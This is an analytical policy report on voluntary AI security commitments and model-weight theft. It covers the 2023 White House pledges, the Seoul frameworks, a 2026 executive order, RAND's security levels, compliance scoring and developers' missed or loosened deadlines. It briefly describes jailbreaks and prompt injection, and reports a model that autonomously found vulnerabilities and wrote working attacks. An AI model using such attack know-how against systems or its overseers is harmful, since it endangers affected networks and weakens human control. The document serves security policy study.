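# Do voluntary security commitments and deadlines without fines change what AI developers do?

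## What have AI developers promised about security, and to whom?

Since 2023, AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, have promised governments and the public that they will keep those models secure. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and others have promised to protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish policies that tie stronger protection to more capable models. Most of these promises carry no fine if a company breaks them. A promise may still change what a company does, because its reputation is at stake or because officials are paying attention, but it may also describe what the company was going to do anyway. Banking and the software industry have similar arrangements. Bank supervisors set dates for banks to correct weaknesses, often without a fine, and researchers who find security flaws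 in software give its maker a fixed time before they publish.

### What a thief gets

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A study of how to protect weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for training. They still need computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

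Stealing a model can harm people outside the company because the thief escapes the developer's controls. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, made a similar point about models whose weights are released on purpose, noting that local use is harder to monitor than use through a company's own interface. If a stolen model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on protection than the public would want, which is a reason for governments to ask for more. By 2023, officials were already worried about theft by foreign states. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, reports warnings from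 Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Nathaniel Fick, then the cyberspace ambassador, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

Stealing a model differs from exploiting a flaw in an AI product. Someone who words a request so that a chatbot ignores its rules, or hides instructions in a web page for the chatbot to follow (known as prompt injection), has misused the model but has not taken its weights. The company can block these tricks by changing the product, but it cannot recall a copied file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

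The two problems overlap. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights leaves out most prompt injection, but it includes prompts that cause a developer's systems to run an attacker's code. It also includes ordinary vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), even those for which a patch (a change that removes the flaw) already exists. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

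### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of them under the heading of security.

In one commitment, the companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is a danger from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee. The companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats that is as strong as the protections for their most valuable trade secrets, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". In the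 other commitment, they agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by a model, or add AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. They did not promise to fix the reported flaws or set a deadline for doing so.

The commitments cover less than the announcement suggests. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are listed among the models already released, so under a literal reading, the companies promised nothing about GPT-4's weights. The clause on weights also leaves out research know-how, which a thief might want just as much. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the study of weights, explains that this know-how is hard to guard because it is scattered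 across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. They set no deadline for protecting model weights, named no inspector and specified no penalty. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and recorded the companies' agreement that weights should be released only when intended and after considering the security risks. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that nobody had explained how a company would decide on an intended release. They also questioned how much force the commitments would have without legislation.

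### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, from 16 organisations. Most of the 2023 group signed again, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government (2024) added more names to its list in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, repeats the 2023 clause on weights almost word for word and again commits the signatories to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It also defines frontier models more broadly, to include models that match the most advanced ones, whereas the 2023 text covered only those that surpass them.

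The new promise was that each signatory would publish a safety framework by a deadline, the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy that links the capabilities of a company's models to safeguards. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

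Some companies already had frontier AI safety policies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It found that developers commonly commit to protecting a model's weights against more sophisticated thieves as the model approaches a threshold, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The commitment to stronger security therefore depends on how close the model is to the threshold, which the developer is usually best placed to know.

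Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. They also promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. The exception makes sense for security, because a detailed description of a company's defences helps attackers, but it also means that outsiders will often have to take the company's word.

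### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of how well they carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

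Under the order's wording, the government would get access to a model before the developer's selected partners, though accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release. The difference matters because some models reach selected partners well before the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving its Mythos model to chosen partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness.

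The order adds little to the protection of model weights. It attaches conditions on cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider risk to the government's access, which seem designed to keep the model safe while officials have it, but it sets no standard for the developer's own defences. It goes somewhat further on software vulnerabilities. It directs agencies to form a clearinghouse, again with voluntary participation by industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and prioritise repairs, though that provision sets no deadline for software makers to patch them.

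The administration had finished the review framework by the beginning of August. It was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders have little other evidence of whether the process changed anything about Astra.

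### How secure is secure enough?

None of these texts specifies how capable an attacker the companies must keep out. RAND's study provides a scale for this, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including all the measures of the levels below it. The researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. The experts then estimated how feasible each way of stealing weights was for each group. RAND generally placed each defence at the level of the least-resourced group that could realistically carry out the attack it guards against, then made adjustments after further rounds of consultation.

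| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews; bug bounties |
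| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat programme; software interfaces that make copying the weights harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

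RAND offered these lists as guidance and said they were not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. A first revision of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

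The measures in the 2023 pledge fall at different levels of RAND's scale. Limiting access to people who need it is an SL1 measure, and a bug bounty belongs to SL2. An insider threat programme first appears at SL3, and SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company that took the insider clause seriously would have to build some way towards SL3. SL4 and SL5 address the foreign intelligence services that worried Nakasone and Fick, so a company could keep its whole pledge and still be vulnerable to them.

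### Who sets the deadline, and who checks

The promises above are some of the instruments that governments, companies and researchers use where no fine applies. The table compares the typical forms of five of these instruments.

| Instrument | Who sets it | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge: a promise that no law requires | The company, often after talks with a government | Nobody by right; journalists and researchers try | Criticism |
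| Safety framework: a policy linking capabilities to safeguards | The company | Mostly its own staff, sometimes an outside reviewer | The company explains itself, or revises the policy |
| Self-set deadline: a date for completing a security measure | The company | Mostly the company | A new date, or silence |
| Supervisory deadline: a date for submitting a plan or correcting a weakness | An authority, for a firm it oversees | The authority's examiners | Closer supervision, and possibly formal action |
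| Disclosure deadline: the time before details of a flaw become public | The finder of the flaw | The finder, who can often test the patch | The finder publishes |

Real cases mix these five instruments. The Seoul date for publishing a framework was part of a pledge, but the governments that announced it were involved in it, and anybody could check whether a document had appeared. Full verification means that someone other than the company checks whether the controls in that document exist and work, which requires access to the company's systems. Of the five instruments, a supervisory deadline is the most likely to come with such verification. A disclosure deadline needs less access because the finder already knows the flaw. It also has a consequence that the company cannot postpone on its own, since customers and attackers learn about the flaw once the finder publishes.

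AI developers both face disclosure deadlines and set them. When a researcher reports a flaw in a chatbot and sets a date for publication, the developer has to fix the flaw by then or accept the publicity. When a developer uses its model to find a flaw in another company's software, the developer sets the date and the other company has to write the patch. Deadlines of this second kind matter more now that frontier models can find long-overlooked vulnerabilities in crucial systems. But they are evidence about how browser makers or operating-system vendors respond to pressure, not about AI developers, which can set strict deadlines for other firms and still be slow to patch their own products.

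### Keeping a promise and being changed by it

Compliance means doing what a commitment says, for whatever reason. A commitment's added effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the commitment. Suppose a company decides in January to give everyone who can access its model weights a hardware security key by June. In March it signs a public pledge to do this, and in June it finishes. It has complied fully, but the pledge changed nothing. Suppose a second company had planned no new measures, promises ten, and completes six. It has broken its promise, although the promise may have led to all six measures. A compliance scorecard would still rank the first company higher.

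The safety frameworks show how hard the distinction is to apply to real companies. Anthropic published its policy on 18 September 2023 and OpenAI published a first version of its own on 18 December, months before either signed the Seoul commitments. The promise to publish a framework therefore required little new from either company. *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), published by the security firm NCC Group on the day of the announcement, also describes the Seoul commitments as building on agreements that AI companies had made six months earlier at Bletchley Park, in Britain.

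Governments may still have influenced the early frameworks. Before its November 2023 summit, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records, and the White House talks that summer may also have played a part. A pledge can also matter later, if it keeps a company from dropping a policy that has become expensive. Publication dates alone cannot show whether either of these things happened. The Seoul deadline could have made more difference to signatories that had no framework in May 2024, so they are a better place to start looking for its added effect.

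## Have AI developers protected model weights as they promised?

Outsiders can't tell whether AI developers protect their model weights as well as they promised, and by the end of 2024 the companies had published very little about it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough count. It compared the 2023 commitments with the public record of 16 companies, the first 15 signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The companies earned an average of 17% of the available points on weight security, the lowest figure for any of the eight commitments, and 11 of them earned no points.

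### How the researchers scored a promise

The White House text doesn't specify what a company must do to keep each commitment. The researchers therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool for blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and similar material available by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at that date, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

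Two researchers independently assigned each of the 480 scores, which covered 16 companies on 30 indicators. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because the questions were yes-or-no, and two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments and on how much the companies' documents varied in detail.

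Three of the indicators concern weight security. The table shows what the researchers looked for and what they found for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What the researchers looked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls specifically for model weights (general good practice in cybersecurity doesn't count) | Yes: research environments dedicated to model security, including the protection of weights | Yes: controls that need two people to act together, and secure software development, with the specific aim of protecting weights |
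| A programme for detecting insider threats to the company's models or AI services | No evidence found | Yes: a company policy indicates that a programme exists |
| Access to weights only for staff whose job requires it (limits on access to data or code don't count) | Yes: an internal service called AccessManager controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | No: the policy covers tools for managing access but doesn't specifically mention restricting access to weights |

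Both companies therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, as did Microsoft. No company scored higher in the researchers' main results.

The two zeros in the table are weak evidence that safeguards were missing. Anthropic lost its point over wording, and a company that builds two-person controls around its weights probably also limits which employees can reach them. Beside OpenAI's zero, the researchers list an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The title suggests that OpenAI was at least recruiting for this kind of work, but an outside article could not earn it a point, and a job advert does not show that a programme was running.

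The points may also be too generous. Anthropic's point for security controls is based on a 2023 document, and the researchers write that the company "is implementing" the measures. A company that plans a control gets the same credit as one that has finished it. The researchers didn't inspect any systems, so neither company had to show that its controls worked. A company with full marks might still be unable to keep out intelligence agencies, because the indicators don't require the measures that RAND reserves for SL4 and SL5.

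### Why some versions give 23%

Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for weight security in the abstract of their October 2025 conference paper, but 22.9% in the results. They give 16.7% in the results of a fuller version of the study.

The difference appears to come from the scoring of one company, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Each of the 16 companies could earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. The researchers name eleven companies with no points, including Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, which makes eight out of 48, or 16.7%. In the detailed tables of the fuller version, however, the researchers give Palantir all three points by default, because to their knowledge it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the total to eleven points, or 22.9%.

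The lower figure is better because it agrees with the list of companies at zero, and a company shouldn't get full marks for guarding something it doesn't have. Excluding Palantir gives 18%. The average for all eight commitments also varies, between 52% and 54%, but this doesn't affect the argument.

A bigger problem with the average is that the commitment fits some signatories badly. The researchers question whether it makes sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to secure model weights. Other signatories publish their weights. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.3 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5, the flagship models by which the researchers judged those two companies. The commitment still covered such models before their release, but theft matters less when the company is about to publish the weights.

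The results are more informative for the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together scored eight of a possible 18 points, or 44%, and the other companies scored none. Even the companies with the most valuable models to steal had documented less than half of what the indicators covered.

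### Does silence mean neglect?

Security teams have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept their promises without publishing evidence of it, and that some may not be allowed to disclose information they have shared with governments. Nvidia, for example, offers its clients services related to detecting insider threats and very likely uses such detection itself, but it got no point for this because it did not clearly disclose that it does.

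The researchers reply that companies could reveal more without weakening their defences. For each of the three measures, at least one company publicly acknowledged it. Announcing that a measure exists also reveals much less than explaining how it works. A thief learns little from hearing that a large AI company watches for dishonest employees, but would learn much more from a list of the alarms it uses.

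A promise can only put pressure on a company if somebody can find out when the company breaks it. Suppose one developer spends heavily on protecting its weights, another spends almost nothing, and both publish the same statement. Customers, journalists and officials will treat them alike, so the first gets no credit for its spending. This is close to what happened. Eight of the signatories published material about how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with the companies' claims. They quote one statement that "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which nearly repeats the commitment and doesn't show whether the company kept it.

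A government agency or a private auditor could inspect a developer's defences in confidence and publish only the verdict, so companies wouldn't have to tell the public everything. Employees can also see whether their company is keeping its promises, and some of them may object if it isn't. But the 2023 commitments gave no outsider the right to inspect, so any confidential inspection depended on a separate agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic did agree to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models so that it could assess the risks of the models themselves. The researchers counted these agreements as information sharing, not as evidence about weight security.

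The scores are therefore best read as a measure of disclosure, since a company could protect its weights well and score zero, or protect them poorly and score a point. Still, 17 months after the first companies signed, most signatories had given the public no specific reason to believe that they had kept this promise. That is a serious criticism of how the White House and the companies designed the commitment, but it is weak evidence about any one company's security.

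### Bug bounties are harder to keep secret

The companies' other security commitment was to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for silence about this than about protecting model weights, because a reward only attracts people who have heard of it. Even Anthropic, whose bug bounty was invitation-only, announced it publicly. Yet the average score for this commitment was only 34.4%, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero.

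The 34.4% figure understates how well the companies kept this promise. The White House text let companies either create a new bounty or add AI systems to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues gave a separate point for each. Adobe and Amazon took the second option and got half marks, although they had done what the text asked. If either option is enough, there is public evidence that all eight companies that scored above zero kept this promise, which raises the rate to 50%.

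The researchers scored companies strictly. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a bounty programme, but they gave it no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Bounty programmes may also be less effective than companies' announcements suggest. The researchers cite a 2024 finding by Longpre and colleagues that company policies on AI bug bounties and protection for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and people who fear being sued for probing a model may not report the flaws they find.

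An earlier check by Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, she asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had carried out the commitments, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on marking AI-generated content, but less evidence of progress on rewarding outside reports.

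For half the signatories, then, there was no public evidence of a measure they had good reason to publicise. This makes secrecy less likely to explain all of the missing evidence on weight security. However, some of these companies do little model development and may have considered both security commitments irrelevant to them.

### What outsiders knew by mid-2026

The evidence behind these scores ends in December 2024, and leading models have become more worth stealing since then. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In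 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Such an order only works if no one else has a copy of the weights.

Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. But the index can't be used to update the 17% figure, because none of its 37 indicators explicitly covers weight protection. The closest are one indicator on bug bounties and four on safety frameworks, where a company's security controls may affect the grade.

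The index is more useful on outside checks. Its reviewers complained that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The table covers the five companies that the Future of Life Institute credits with publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks. It gives each company's grade for its framework and the institute's most relevant remark about outside checks or enforcement. The remarks are about each framework as a whole, and weight security is only one part of that.

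| Developer | Grade for safety framework | Remark on checks or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Has made commitments to third-party audits |
| OpenAI | C+ | Should make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside |
| Google DeepMind | C | Should establish an independent audit |
| Meta | C- | Should establish ways of auditing its framework |
| xAI | D | Has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to decisions about deployment |

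Anthropic has the best entry here, but its commitment to an audit remains a promise until an auditor completes the work. Developers can also withdraw such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers found four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Developers' own descriptions of their security are hard to compare. Anthropic got a point for an insider programme that is part of its ASL-2 Security Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale Anthropic devised for its own policy, and ASL-2 is not the same as RAND's SL2. OpenAI's points, as Wang and colleagues summarise the evidence, were for particular measures, with no overall level. Anyone comparing how well the two companies protected their weights at the end of 2024 would have had to compare a grade on Anthropic's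 own scale with a short list of tools. Neither company's points depended on an outsider having tested its defences.

The Future of Life Institute could ask the companies directly about weight security, since it already surveys them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five also answered the next survey, in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Taking part counts towards a company's grade, so companies have some reason to reply. The survey has sections on whistleblowing, testing by outsiders, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices, but none devoted to security. A company could say whether and when an outsider had tested the protection of its weights without revealing anything useful to a thief.

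### Did signing make companies more secure?

Companies that signed the White House commitments earlier scored higher in Wang and colleagues' study. In the conference paper, the seven that signed in July 2023 average 69.0% across all eight commitments, and the eight that signed that September average 44.6%. The gap is wider on weight security, where the July group scored eight of 21 possible points (38%) and no later signatory scored any, excluding Palantir's default points.

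Signing two months earlier can't explain much of the difference, because both groups had at least 15 months between signing and the end of the study. The researchers suggest that the July group's business practices already suited the commitments better. This is plausible for weight security in particular, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had expensive models that rivals wanted and would have had a strong reason to guard them even without the commitments. The study can't separate the effect of the commitments from the effect of these business incentives, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no companies that declined to sign.

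The 2026 index includes companies that never signed the White House commitments, but its grades cover safety in general, not weight security specifically. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), the four White House signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) average 2.07, and the other five companies average 0.64. The commitments may not explain this gap, because the signatories include the companies that were already furthest ahead when they signed.

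The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better comparison because three of those other five companies signed them: xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original signatories. The three signatories average 0.62 and the other two average 0.67, so these grades don't suggest that signing led to large improvements. But five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and an effect on security could be hidden in a grade that also covers topics such as whistleblowing and watermarks.

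These newer signatories had also promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. More than a year after the summit, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had not published a framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. xAI had published a framework, and so had Meta, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether they did so because of the Seoul promise. The institute observes that the leading developers published and updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so the law may be part of the reason.

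Changes in the grades over time don't show whether the commitments affected security either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Future of Life Institute reviewers raised Meta from D to D+, lowered OpenAI from C+ to C, and left Anthropic and Google DeepMind unchanged. Of the four other companies graded in both editions, three received lower grades and Alibaba's stayed the same. The White House signatories thus did a little better, but this comparison starts more than two years after the first companies signed, when any immediate effect on their security would already have happened.

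To tell whether the promise made a difference, researchers would need to know what each company had planned before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify which actions they would not otherwise have taken. A company has an interest in crediting its promise with work that was already under way, so its own account wouldn't be enough. Dated budgets and project plans from before and after the signing would be much better evidence, and an outsider could inspect them in confidence.

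## Do developers keep their own security deadlines when a launch is near?

A promise with a date is easier to check than a general promise to protect model weights, because outsiders can at least see when the date has passed. AI developers have a mixed record on these promises. Nearly half of the companies that promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 missed the date. Anthropic loosened a security requirement in the same month as a launch that depended on it, and later postponed another security goal ten days before it was due. But in August 2026, OpenAI held up work on its Astra model, citing a rule it had written for itself the year before.

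The table lists the main promises in the order in which they fell due.

| Promise | Due | Outcome | Change of date or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models for dangerous capabilities every three months | 2024 | Three days late | Anthropic extended the interval to six months |
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | 11 of 20 published one, including a draft from xAI | None |
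| xAI: publish a final version of its framework | 10 May 2025 | Published on 20 August 2025 | None before the date |
| Anthropic: meet its ASL-3 security standard when a model requires it | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 | On 14 May Anthropic excluded more insiders from the standard |
| Anthropic: begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April | More detailed goals replaced this one |
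| Anthropic: list what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September, according to Anthropic | On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September |
| OpenAI: have safeguards in place during development of a "Critical" model | When a model reaches that level | OpenAI paused non-compliant work on Astra on 7 August 2026 | OpenAI began rewriting the framework |
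| Anthropic: build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic | "Provable inference" became "inference verification" |
| Anthropic: complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due | Anthropic added two areas in October 2026 |

### The Seoul deadline and xAI's own date

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 20 signatories in the months after Paris, including four that had joined after Seoul. Eleven had published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. Samsung had also published one, for AI that runs on devices, and IBM had summarised its existing practices. The other seven, including Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu, had published no framework.

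Few of these companies published a framework later. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, and Nvidia's was the only new one. The four companies that joined late had less time to prepare, so missing the deadline is weaker evidence against them.

The promise covered the framework's contents as well as its publication. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

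xAI came close to meeting the deadline in form only. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The timing suggests that the summit prompted xAI to publish something, which is some evidence of an added effect, though a small one. xAI then set itself a date of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported from the Midas Project's findings.

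The fuller version by xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after the company's own deadline and six months after the one it had agreed to in Seoul. It describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which commits the company to little. Two later versions are poor evidence about voluntary deadlines because xAI also had a legal reason to produce them. In the first, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) wrote that it complied with a California law on frontier AI. The same legal reason existed when the second, by xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June.

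### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's public history of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes the company's own lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial, and outsiders probably would not have known about it without the disclosure.

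A May 2025 change to Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, one step above ASL-2 on the company's own scale, matters more for the theft of weights. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would need a colleague's approval to reach the weights, and would get only temporary access. The company would plant fake weights to catch intruders and run a structured programme against insider threats.

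On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company who were both highly skilled and under a state's influence. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as separate groups. Read literally, the old standard required Anthropic to defend against a skilled engineer who planned to steal the model weights for money, with no state involved, and the new one did not. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

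Anthropic called the revision minor. There is a reasonable case for the change, because skilled insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, and a company that can't stop them should not claim it can. The footnote also left the planned insider programme in place. But most engineers at an AI company are sophisticated, and some need access to the weights for their work, so the new exclusion covers many of the people best placed to steal the weights. The 2023 White House pledge had specifically mentioned insiders.

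The public record does not show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard in time for the launch. If it could not, the deadline led it to lower the standard instead of improving its security. If its defences already met the old standard, the change made no practical difference at launch but left the company free to do less later. An internal assessment from before 14 May could show which happened.

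Another ASL-3 safeguard, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models helping anyone to make biological weapons, did not run on conversations with contractors for almost a year after the launch, from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported this from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The filters guard against misuse, not theft, but the gap shows that a company can launch a model under a standard without putting every part of that standard into practice, and that outsiders may not learn this for more than a year.

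### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It reasons that careful developers who held back alone could fall behind, and would then lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

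Part of this argument is sound for security. According to RAND's assessment, a company that promised on its own to keep out the most capable states probably could not keep that promise. However, a rule that binds a company only when its rivals also follow it is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no real commitments, and that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful restriction on decisions to release a model. The first objection is largely right, because Anthropic reserves the right to change the roadmap. But outsiders know when a dated goal is due, which is one advantage over a rule that applies when a model crosses a threshold.

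Some later revisions added oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The company also clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to. Separately, it maintains a compliance framework for California law, which covers the protection of model weights (Anthropic, 2026).

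### Which roadmap goals has Anthropic met?

Three security goals had come due by late November 2026. Anthropic (2026) records every change to the roadmap, including the correction of a mistyped date. The public version omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full text, so they are better placed than outsiders to notice if the company quietly abandons a goal.

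Anthropic met the easiest goal more or less on time. It had promised to select and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April, and reported on 2 April that it had begun two. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the original candidates, which included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. That project would have addressed the risk from some of the insiders excluded from ASL-3 the year before. Anthropic did not choose it, though the company may be vetting staff outside the roadmap.

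One of the chosen projects explores how Anthropic could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. In the first phase, Anthropic was to list the components it would need and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May, but on 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September. It said the resources would do more good if spent on its long list of ordinary security improvements, due in July 2027. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

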